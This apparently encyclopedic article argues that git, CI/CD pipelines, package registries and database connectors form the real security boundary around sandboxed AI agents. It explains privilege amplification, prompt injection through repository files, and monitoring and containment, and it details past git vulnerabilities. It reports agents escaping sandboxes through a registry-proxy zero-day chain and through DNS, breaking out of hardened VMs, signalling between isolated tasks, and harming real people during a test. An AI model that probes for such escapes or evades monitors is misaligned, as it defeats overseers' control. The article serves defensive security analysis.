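# Intermediary software as the security boundary for AI agents

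## Agents, intermediary software and trusted components

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. A program around the model, the harness, turns the model's output into tool calls and decides which of them need a person's approval. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, coding agents often have read and write access to source code, permission to run shell commands and install packages, a connection to the systems that build and test software, and sometimes access to production services. The survey ranks autonomy on a six-level scale and singles out two steps between levels as important for security. One is the step to the level where a person reviews only the finished result. From that level up, a mistake can reach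 shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

Operators commonly run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A sealed sandbox would be safe but nearly useless, because the agent couldn't deliver its work, such as a repaired program, to the people who asked for it. So operators leave a few openings and put ordinary software at each, such as git, which stores and exchanges versions of code; a CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) system, which builds, tests and releases software automatically when code changes; a package registry, which supplies ready-made libraries; or a database. Software in this position is an intermediary, meaning that the agent must go through it to affect anything outside the sandbox. An operator's claim that the agent is contained is therefore also a claim about these programs.

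### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its invoicing program. The agent copies the code from the company's git server into its sandbox and edits a file. The fix needs a newer version of a date library, so the agent installs one. It then sends the change to the server as a new branch, a separate line of development. This starts a pipeline, which builds the program on another machine and runs all its tests. One test fails on an odd customer record, and the agent queries a database to see what such records look like.

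| Intermediary | What it receives from the agent | Authority it acts with |
|---|---|---|
| Git client | Commands, and a folder of files the agent can change | The account that runs it, plus any server credential stored there |
| Git server | New versions of files, branch names | The server's own account, which can write to every project it stores |
| Package registry | The name and version of a package | The registry's own account, often with internet access that the sandbox lacks |
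| CI/CD system | The pushed code, sometimes including instructions for the pipeline | The account on the build machine, a token for the project, and stored passwords or keys |
| Database | A query | The database role behind the login |

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term ambient authority for the credentials, network access and operating-system privileges that a tool gets from its environment, whether or not the task needs them. An agent may run in a container with few privileges but trigger a pipeline that has production credentials and permission to deploy. Goel calls this privilege amplification, and it requires no software flaw.

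### Git

A git repository is an ordinary folder with a subfolder named .git at the top level. According to Git's manual, .git holds a compressed database of the project's whole history and named pointers into that history, such as branches. It also holds the repository's configuration and hooks. Hooks are programs that git runs automatically at certain events, such as after a checkout, which writes a chosen version of the files into the folder. Some configuration settings also name programs for git to run. Anyone who can write inside .git can therefore decide what runs the next time somebody uses git there.

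Cloning a Git repository from a server copies its history but not its configuration or hooks, so the manual describes cloning untrusted content as generally safe. But running Git inside a .git folder that came from an untrusted source is not safe. Barbosa's *Git vulnerability* quotes a Git developer as saying that, under Git's threat model, the files in .git are trusted and normal file permissions should protect them. The developer added that many of Git's past vulnerabilities had involved some way of writing into .git from the checked-out files.

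By default, git also stops with an error when another user owns the repository. This check doesn't protect a user who unpacks a stranger's archive, because the user then owns the files. It also suits agents poorly. An agent works in the folder for hours, often under an account that can write to .git, and its operator may not want to trust what it leaves there.

A submodule is a repository embedded inside another one. According to Git's page on submodules, the outer repository contains a file, .gitmodules, that maps each submodule's name to a path in the folder and suggests an address to fetch it from. Git checks out submodules only if the user asks for them. It then uses .gitmodules, which arrived with the clone, to help determine which other servers to contact and where on the disk to write.

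Git runs as a client on the machine where someone works and as a server that stores the shared copy. Both can run hooks, but the hooks chapter in Git's online book advises administrators to enforce policy on the server, because cloning does not copy client hooks and users can set an option to skip the check that runs before a commit (a recorded change). A client-side check inside an agent's sandbox likewise works only as long as the agent leaves it on. A server hook, by contrast, can reject an incoming push. Git's developers also warn in the manual that the server program answering clone and fetch requests has a large attack surface, and they recommend running it under an account with few privileges.

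### Pipelines, registries and database roles

GitHub, a company that hosts git repositories, offers a CI/CD service called GitHub Actions. Most other CI/CD services have similar parts. A workflow is a set of jobs described in a file in the repository, and an event, such as a push, starts it. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. Each step of a job is either a shell script or an "action", a reusable piece of code that may come from a third party. GitHub's own runners start every run in a fresh virtual machine. Organisations can also supply their own runners, but they must then clean them between runs themselves.

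GitHub gives each job a new token when it starts. The token is limited to one repository and expires when the job ends or after a maximum lifetime (six hours on GitHub's runners). The organisation stores any other credentials, such as a key to a cloud account, as secrets. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow explicitly includes it, and an organisation can require a reviewer's approval before a job gets certain secrets. GitHub automatically removes secrets from the logs but does not guarantee that it will catch them all, because a secret can appear there in altered form. The workflow file is in the same repository that the agent edits, so an agent that can push a branch can also change the instructions that the runner follows, unless the operator has set rules against it.

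A package registry is a server that stores libraries by name and version number. The best-known public ones are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package manager on the client requests a package, finds the other packages it depends on, downloads them all and, in many programming languages, runs some of their code during installation. Companies often place a private registry between the package manager and the public registry to fetch packages and keep copies. For a sandboxed agent, the private registry may be the only component with egress, meaning that it can send network traffic out of the controlled environment. A package registry failed at OpenAI in 2026.

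Databases control access through roles. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a role can own tables and grant other roles privileges on them (*Database Roles*). A role can act as a single user, a group or both, and a member role can use the privileges of the role it belongs to. An agent often reaches the database through a connector, a small server that offers it a fixed set of operations on another system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such tools that dates from November 2024. The connector holds the login, so the database checks that login's role and has no record of which agent or person is behind the query.

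### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Computer security's standard requirements for software in this position come from a panel that advised the US Air Force in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) observed that the usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users. A barrier does not protect against what the panel called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write and run programs. An agent with a shell in a sandbox has the same kind of access, whatever its intentions.

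The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that the monitor run on every such attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. This matters for everything an agent calls, because if the designers suspend the checks for a group of programs, those programs become "part of the security apparatus" and must also be tamper-proof and small.

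The panel illustrated this with GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was too large to serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. The arrangement is much the same when a sandboxed agent calls a git server or a database. The sandbox confines the agent as the memory check confined the program, but the intermediary runs outside the sandbox.

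Anderson also did not accept an unsuccessful break-in as proof of safety. Every known team that had tried to penetrate a system had succeeded, and if one had failed, the fair conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown. The panel was more hopeful about narrow systems. If users could only send queries, existing machines could serve people with different clearances, provided that every reference to the data passed the check and nobody had planted a trap door in the underlying software. The argument for giving an agent a connector with a few fixed operations, rather than a general login, is similar.

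A trusted component is a part whose failure breaks a system's security claim, whether or not it deserves the trust. The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s made "trusted computing base" the standard name for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure.

### The confused deputy

A program can check every request and still do harm if it checks the wrong party's rights. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into runnable form, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed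 the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever had started it. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for each file. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone added the licence. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could give only tokens they already had.

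Hardy's employer built an operating system on capabilities, so it had an interest in the remedy he proposed, but his diagnosis does not depend on that remedy. A confused deputy is any program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Intermediaries are natural candidates. For example, a connector that logs in to the database as an administrator, or a runner that holds a deployment key, uses its own authority to carry out the agent's requests.

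### Where hostile input comes from

Jha and colleagues sort the adversaries of coding agents into five classes by capability. When judging an intermediary, it helps to ask the simpler questions of who wrote the input and what it acts on.

An attacker can write a file that exploits a flaw in the agent's tools. For example, the agent might clone a repository containing a file that triggers a flaw in git. The model may never read the file, and its judgement does not affect whether the attack works.

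An attacker can also use prompt injection, in which the agent reads a project's documentation, a bug report or a tool's output and wrongly follows a passage in it as an instruction. Such passages are hard to filter out because, as Jha and colleagues point out, documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a program. Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with instructions planted in repository files. It behaved unsafely in nine of ten undefended runs. Ten runs of an older model, in a setting built to show the problem, are weak evidence of how often current agents fail, but they do show that the attack can work without a conventional software vulnerability.

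Even without an attacker, an agent can pursue a goal that its operators did not intend, such as getting the tests to pass by any available route. The agent then writes the intermediary's input itself, reads the error message and tries something else. Goel's threat model excludes this case because it assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that the infrastructure works correctly. Jha and colleagues come closer to covering it, since they treat an agent whose own decisions are unreliable as an adversary, even when nobody has manipulated it.

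These sources call for different remedies. An update to git can stop the hostile file but doesn't prevent prompt injection. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help against a file the model never reads, or against an agent that became misaligned without outside influence. Limits on what the intermediary accepts and may do are relevant to all of these sources, because the intermediary can receive identical damaging requests from a manipulated agent and a misaligned one.

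### Reading a vulnerability record

Much of the public evidence about flaws in this software is in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each published vulnerability a number such as CVE-2022-24765. The year in the number is usually when someone reserved it or made the flaw public, and the flaw itself may be much older. Each entry briefly describes the error, names the product and affected versions, and links to further material, of which the maker's own advisory is usually the most informative. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes how CVE-2022-24765 affected machines with several users. Git could read configuration that another user had placed in a folder higher up, which let that user choose commands for git to run. A new version of git fixed the flaw. The number of entries for a program can reflect how many people have looked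 for flaws as well as the quality of its code, so a program with no entries is not necessarily secure.

Many entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, and how much the attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. It measures how severe an attack would be but not how likely one is.

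Some of the assumptions behind these answers don't hold for agents. A flaw scores lower if a user must first clone a repository, but an unattended agent may do so many times a day. It also scores lower if the attacker needs an account on the machine, but an agent in a sandbox already has one. Conversely, a critical flaw may matter little in a sandbox that holds no credentials and that the operator deletes after each task. Someone running agents has to reconsider the answers rather than rely on the total score.

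Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it launched with an order that federal civilian agencies fix each listed flaw by a set date. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A listing is therefore strong evidence of real attacks. Victims may not notice or report an attack, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety. Neither the catalogue nor a severity score can give advance warning of a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone exploits before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix.

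## How the safety argument comes to rest on the intermediary

An operator who claims to have contained an agent is making an argument, even if nobody has written it down. Suppose a sandboxed agent may fetch libraries through a private package registry and may do nothing else outside. The argument then has four premises:

1. The agent has no route out of the sandbox except the registry.
2. The registry permits only the operations on a list, such as downloading a package by name and version.
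3. The registry enforces that list against any input the agent can send.
4. The registry's credentials and network access give it no more authority than the listed operations need.

If all of this is true, the agent can affect the outside world only through the listed operations, but those operations may still cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of their hacking ability. The agents misused internet access, which was on the list. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the testers had allowed it so that the agents would have the same tools as an attacker.

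### The evidence behind each premise

To show that the agent has no other route, an operator can list every network connection, device and shared folder that the sandbox can reach, and try each one from inside. But people overlook routes they don't think of as routes. Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), an essay by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mentions that OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that turns internet names into numerical addresses. Whether the agent has another route also depends on the software that forms the sandbox. For a container, that is mainly the kernel, the core of the operating system, which all containers on a machine share. For a virtual machine, it is the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

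The list of permitted operations is easier to check, because someone can compare it with the registry's configuration. Registries usually also have functions for publishing packages and for administration, so the operator needs evidence that the agent can't use those. Configurations change, so the comparison is only valid for the day someone made it.

The operator checks authority in a similar way, by listing every credential the registry holds and every network address it may contact, then striking out whatever the permitted operations don't need. The premise that the intermediary has no excess authority is often false from the start, because many intermediaries serve a whole company. A git server that stores every project must be able to write to every project, while any one agent's permitted operations may cover a single repository. Goel's privilege amplification, in which an agent triggers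 a more powerful process without exploiting any flaw, also violates this premise.

The claim about enforcement is different because it covers every input the agent could send. Testing can't establish it, since even a million tests without a failure leave an unlimited number of inputs untried. A mathematical proof could, but proofs are much easier for small programs than for large ones, which is one reason Anderson's panel wanted its reference monitor to be small. However many tests the registry has passed, a single vulnerability disproves the claim if it lets an input make the registry do something not on the list.

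The flaw then undermines the rest of the argument. If it lets the agent run its own code on the registry's machine, the agent can use the registry's internet connection as a new route out, along with any credentials stored there. The agent would gain little from this if the registry's authority really were no greater than the list required. But a registry that fetches packages from the public internet usually has to send requests there, and once the agent has taken over the registry, only something outside the registry can restrict what those requests contain.

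### Safety cases

A safety case is a formal version of this kind of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an orderly argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. The paper divides a safety case into four components. For the agent and its registry, the objective might be to keep the chance of an escape below a stated figure. The argument would be the premises above, and the evidence would be the tests and configuration reviews. The scope would name the model, the sandbox and the version of the registry. A more capable model would fall outside the scope, and the operator would have to make the case again. In one of the paper's examples, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt a model and build tools around it, and must then write a new case.

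The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. A safety case has to show that the outcome is safe, so following a design standard or using the best available test methods isn't enough. Safety cases came into use in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that design rules were enough. Critics have since argued that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues conceded that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

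In 2024, the easiest way to argue that a model was safe was to say it was not capable enough to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need other arguments later, either that their safeguards worked or that the model would not use its dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on August 7 that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. Those other arguments are now needed for hacking, because an operator can no longer argue that such an agent couldn't exploit a flaw in a registry if there were one.

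The point at which developers need a safety case has also moved earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, an earlier stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents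 in which a model was misaligned.

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, described the operational side of OpenAI's training safety principles. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority security alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. If a model turns out to be misaligned, OpenAI should be able to trace everything that made use of it.

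A reviewer with a veto can refuse to sign until someone produces evidence about the registry. But rules about who signs and who answers for the result only govern process, so a run could satisfy them all even if nobody had good reason to think that the registry enforced its list. A post on the Alignment Forum, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, made a related objection before the guidelines appeared. OpenAI's safety framework requires it to halt development of a model with critical cyber capability until it has specified controls that meet the matching standard. According to the post, OpenAI had never published that standard, so outsiders learn nothing from hearing that it followed the procedure. There is no outside standard to use instead. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* said that progress had outpaced several practices for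 managing risk, and that the institute hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has reported that some developers and outside researchers are starting to use tests of individual safeguards to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how the safeguards work together. A small calculation with invented figures shows why the combination matters so much.

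Suppose an agent can reach five intermediaries, and each has a 2% chance in any month of having a flaw that the agent can use. A flaw in any one of them is enough for the security boundary to fail. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Over a year, there are sixty chances to fail instead of five, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%.

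Suppose instead that the agent has only one way out, which passes through two layers, such as a registry and a separate gateway that checks the registry's traffic. If each layer has a 2% chance of failing in a month and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same month is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

Real layers are rarely independent. They may run on the same kernel, use the same library to read incoming data or accept the same administrator's password. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. The model divides each layer's failures into a share β (beta) that disables every layer at once and a remainder that strikes each layer separately. If p is the chance that one layer fails, the chance that two layers fail together is

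βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 2% and β at one tenth, the first term is 0.2% and the second is about 0.03%. The total is about 0.23%, nearly six times the figure for independent layers, and most of it comes from shared failures.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of failure in a month | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One intermediary | 2% | 22% |
| Five intermediaries, any of which can let the agent out | 9.6% | 70% |
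| Two independent layers, both of which must fail | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Two layers that share a tenth of their failures | 0.23% | 2.8% |
| Three layers that share a tenth of their failures | 0.20% | 2.4% |

A third layer hardly helps, because the shared failures get through it too. With two layers, halving the proportion of shared failures would bring the monthly figure down to about 0.14%. An operator who can make only one improvement should therefore usually make the existing layers less alike rather than add another of the same sort.

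Even the better figures are far from what other industries accept. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues defined unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. Most escapes would probably do much less harm than that. But with a 2.8% yearly chance of escape, a developer relying on containment would have to show that fewer than about one escape in 275,000 leads to such an event.

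The calculation's most important omission is an adversary who searches for flaws. A pump in a power station fails without anyone trying to break it, but an agent can send an input, read the error message and try again, and it can concentrate on whichever of the five intermediaries is weakest. The attempts of a thousand agents against the same registry also aren't independent, because they all face the same flaws, and if one agent finds a flaw and can tell the others, they can all use it. The 2% therefore depends partly on the agent, and a more capable or more persistent model would raise it even if the software stayed the same. OpenAI has described how its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of the sandbox, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

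The monthly figures for two layers also assume that both must fail in the same month. But an agent that has taken over the registry can wait there, or attack the gateway from a better position, until someone notices or repairs the first flaw. Measured rates of discovery and repair would be a better starting point than an invented 2%.

Uncertainty about the 2% also raises the chance that both layers fail. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, and is the same for both layers because the same team built them. The average is still 2%, but the average chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.07%, because when one layer has the higher failure rate, the other does too.

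For these reasons, the model is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating risk. In its August post, OpenAI described network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. In terms of the example, the company was replacing a design that any single failure could defeat with one that would take at least two failures to defeat.

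### Where the boundary lies

The intermediary can be considered the real boundary because an operator can close every other opening but not this one. The intermediary must accept what the agent sends and act on it outside the sandbox, and it is often a large program whose makers expected cooperative users. Green recounts how a chain of zero-days in the package-registry proxy at OpenAI, the agents' only permitted egress, gave them a way onto the internet. OpenAI's later rules address the same concern by requiring stronger sandboxes both for code that a model has written and for software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output, a description that fits an intermediary.

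OpenAI has since gone further and now trains its frontier models in an environment with no internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This reduces the intermediary's role but probably doesn't end it, since somebody still has to bring software in and take results out. It also suits training better than everyday work, in which an agent has to deliver what it makes.

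A different answer is that the kernel or hypervisor is the boundary, because an agent that breaks it no longer needs the intermediary. This software separates the agent from everything else on the machine, including credentials and the programs that monitor it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that when the company had its strongest models attack its own containment, they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

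Even a perfect hypervisor would not stop a git server from carrying out a damaging request, for the same reason that memory protection did not make the GCOS III operating system safe to call. The kernel still matters, because if the sandbox and the intermediary run on the same version of it, one flaw may compromise both. In the worked example, that risk would be part of β.

Both answers assume that software flaws are the main problem. A more common problem may be that the software works correctly but an operator has given the agent too many permissions. In the AISI incident, for example, the testers had provided the internet access themselves. The institute responded with tighter controls on that access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests, rather than a software fix. Excessive permissions also take less skill to exploit than software flaws, because the agent only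 has to use the access it already has.

It is hard to tell from public records how much more often permissions fail than code. The CVE catalogue records flaws in products, and giving a connector an administrator's login is not a product flaw. Anyone who counts CVEs will therefore see many errors in code and few in permissions, whatever the true proportions. The advice to check the list and the credentials first is still sound, even for someone who thinks a flaw in the code would do more harm, because an operator can read a configuration in an afternoon and nobody can read a whole git server that quickly.

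The remaining view is that no boundary is good enough alone, so the safety argument must also rest on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring it. OpenAI's August post takes this position and names three safeguards: monitoring to detect trouble, alignment to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. A flaw in the registry is much less dangerous if the agent doesn't look for flaws, at least when no outsider is sending hostile files. Monitoring can catch an agent that does look for them, whichever route it tries.

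Monitoring takes time, however. In August OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November the company could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and had made the stop automatic if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The remaining delay is mainly in noticing a problem and deciding whether to stop the model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

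Monitoring is also not independent of the agent it watches. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent were trained similarly, they may have similar weaknesses, and the beta-factor calculation would apply to them too.

How far a safety argument can rely on the model's behaviour depends on the model's stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, prioritises containment during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model. This order makes sense because a model in training may not yet have had its safety training. The model's behaviour can be even less reliable in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models that got past its isolation controls were running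 with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of the risk. In those settings the operator has the least reason to trust the agent, so the safety argument has to rely mostly on the sandbox and the intermediary.

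## Published vulnerabilities in git

The 2% monthly failure rate in the worked example was invented. Git's real record of security advisories goes back more than a decade. CVE counts are too unreliable to give a better percentage, but the advisories show which assumptions git's developers made and how those assumptions failed. Many of the flaws let somebody else's data into the .git folder, where hooks and configuration settings name programs for git to run. Most of the flaws harm the client, and the rest harm the hosting server.

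### Names that the file system reads differently

Git refuses to check out a file whose path leads into .git. Until December 2014, it compared names exactly, on the assumption that different names meant different folders. But the usual file systems on Windows and macOS ignore case, and the Mac one also ignored certain invisible characters. A repository could therefore contain a folder whose name passed git's check but which the file system opened as .git. Checking out such a repository overwrote the user's configuration, which let the attacker choose a command for git to run. The fix for this vulnerability, CVE-2014-9390, made git reject names that those file systems would treat as .git. GitHub also blocked pushes containing such names and scanned the repositories it already stored.

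The same difference caused CVE-2024-32002 in May 2024, in a place the 2014 check didn't cover. On a file system that ignored capitalization, git could treat a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) and a submodule's folder as two separate paths when they were the same one. Git then followed the link and wrote the submodule's files into .git. These could include a hook, which ran before the clone had finished and the user could inspect anything.

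The fix made git check for symbolic links in a submodule's path before writing there. As a broader precaution, the same release also stopped git from running hooks that had appeared during a clone. The developers removed this precaution in the next release because it broke Git LFS, a popular extension for large files that installs its own hooks during a clone.

### Values passed on as command options

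Git often starts other programs and passes values to them. By convention, a value that begins with a hyphen is an option, which changes what the program does. CVE-2017-1000117, from August 2017, came from the assumption that a server's name would never begin with a hyphen. Git passed the name to ssh, the program that makes encrypted connections, and ssh treated it as an option, so a malicious address could make the user's machine run a program. The fix made git reject such names. Two other version control systems, Mercurial and Subversion, had the same flaw.

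CVE-2018-17456, published a year later, was the same error inside git itself. To fetch a submodule, git starts a second copy of itself and passes it the address from .gitmodules, the file that lists a repository's submodules. The second copy treated an address that began with a hyphen as an option, so a recursive clone, which also fetches the submodules, could run the attacker's code. Git now marks where the options end and rejects addresses that begin with a hyphen. The developers added the check to git's tool for inspecting repositories, so that a hosting server can refuse a repository with such an address when it arrives.

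Listing the dangerous options is more fragile than marking the end of the options, which works for any value, because the list has to be complete wherever the program uses it. The JavaScript library simple-git, which other programs use to run git, had a guard against certain unsafe options. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-134815* (2026), the guard did not cover some operations, so anyone who could influence the values passed to them could run commands on the machine. The flaw scored 9.2, and version 4.1.0 fixed it in November 2026.

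### Submodule names used as paths

Git stores each submodule's history in a folder inside the outer repository's .git. Until May 2018, it named that folder after the submodule without checking the name, which the repository's author chooses in .gitmodules. In CVE-2018-11235, a name could lead out of the intended folder to another one that had arrived with the clone and contained hooks, which a recursive clone then ran. Git now rejects names that lead upwards out of the folder, and hosting servers can reject them too.

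Many programs read repositories with their own code, and in 2026 several were found to have errors of this kind, eight years after git had fixed its own. In gitoxide, a Rust implementation of git, a submodule's name could lead to a different repository on the machine. gitoxide then fully trusted that repository and could read the credentials in its configuration, according to GitLab's *GHSA-p3hw-mv63-rf9w* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-76222* (2026) reports that GitPython, a Python library, could create repositories anywhere on the disk. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that lazygit, a menu-driven interface for git, could delete a folder outside the repository when someone removed a submodule.

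Dulwich, another Python library, accepted submodule paths that let an attacker place a hook. OSV's *CVE-2026-52726* (2026) describes the flaw as remote code execution in its summary, but its score of 7.5 accounts only for interruption of service, so sorting vulnerabilities by score would rank this one too low.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-45571* (2026) explains how a similar flaw arose in go-git, a Go library. Git had added the missing path checks years earlier, but go-git no longer matched them. Updating git doesn't fix any of these programs, so a safety case that gives only git's version number omits part of the software that reads the agent's files.

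### Configuration in a folder that someone else owns

CVE-2022-24765 let one user run commands as another through git's configuration. Git used the configuration of any repository it found above the current folder without checking who owned it. The April 2022 fix added an ownership check, except for folders the user has listed as safe.

That check needed several repairs. In July 2022, CVE-2022-29187 showed that administrators could still be at risk in a shared folder that their account owned but where others could create a repository. Git then began to check who owned the .git folder as well. The Linux distribution Ubuntu had to correct its own version of the fix more than once. *USN-5376-4* repaired a fault that kept users from setting the safety checks on the command line, and *USN-5376-5* repaired one that interfered with configuration files that include other files. Like the withdrawn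 precaution of 2024, these repairs show that git's developers can't simply forbid everything risky, because many people rely on the behaviour that an attacker would use.

### Memory errors

Git is written mostly in C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has reserved. In January 2023 the security company X41 published an audit of git's source code that it had carried out with GitLab, which makes a git hosting server. The audit had 35 findings, two of them critical.

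CVE-2022-23521 was in the code that reads .gitattributes, a file that sets how git treats particular files in a project. The code stored its counts of entries in integers that were too small for an enormous file. When a count overflowed, git could read and write memory that it shouldn't, which might have let an attacker run code. Reading the file from the index, git's internal list of files, was more dangerous than reading it from disk, because git split very long lines only when reading from disk. The fix makes git ignore lines and files above a certain size.

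CVE-2022-41903 was an integer overflow in the code git uses to pad columns in log listings. Users choose the layout of their own listings, but git can also expand layout codes in a project's files when it archives the project. Hosting servers make archives on request, so text from a stranger's repository could reach the faulty code on the server. The fix limits the padding and uses wider integers in the calculation.

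The auditors also reported many less serious integer errors, and the same kind of error caused some of the flaws that the Git project fixed in November 2026.

### CVE-2025-48384 in detail

Windows programs end each line with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed. Git's configuration files hold one setting per line, and when git reads a setting, it drops any carriage return at the end. When git writes a value that could be misread, it puts the value in quotation marks to protect it. Until July 2025, git didn't add quotation marks for a carriage return at the end of a value, so it wrote the character to the file but dropped it when reading the value back.

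According to GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced*, git records each submodule's path in its configuration and later reads it back. If the path ended in a carriage return, git dropped that character when reading the path and put the submodule's files in the wrong place. If a symbolic link already pointed from the shortened path to the submodule's hooks folder, git put the files there and could run one of them as a hook after the checkout.

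Git's code for writing values and its code for reading them each followed a sensible rule, and tests of either one alone would probably have passed. But a value could change when git wrote it and read it back. The fix was to quote values that would otherwise be shortened when read. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48384* calls this a line-end handling flaw, while CISA calls it a link following vulnerability. A count of only the flaws labelled as parsing errors would miss CISA's version.

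OSV's *CVE-2025-48384* (2025) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 8.0. The score is not higher partly because a user must first clone the repository, but that requirement offers little protection when an agent runs unattended. Removing the user-action requirement from the scoring formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the score to 8.5.

CISA has listed the flaw as exploited, even though exploiting it requires an unusual combination of circumstances. GCVE, a vulnerability database that reproduces the listing, gives 15 September 2025 as the deadline for federal agencies to act and lists any use in ransomware as unknown.

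The same release fixed CVE-2025-48385, a flaw in a feature that reduces a server's load by directing the client to fetch part of a clone from somewhere else. The client didn't properly check the server's instructions, so a malicious server could make it write a file anywhere the user had permission to write. Four of the other flaws were in Gitk and Git GUI, two graphical programs that come with git. On Windows, for example, Git GUI could run a program from the repository if it had the same name as a common tool. GitHub wrote that none of the flaws affected its hosting service or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

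### Passwords sent to the wrong server

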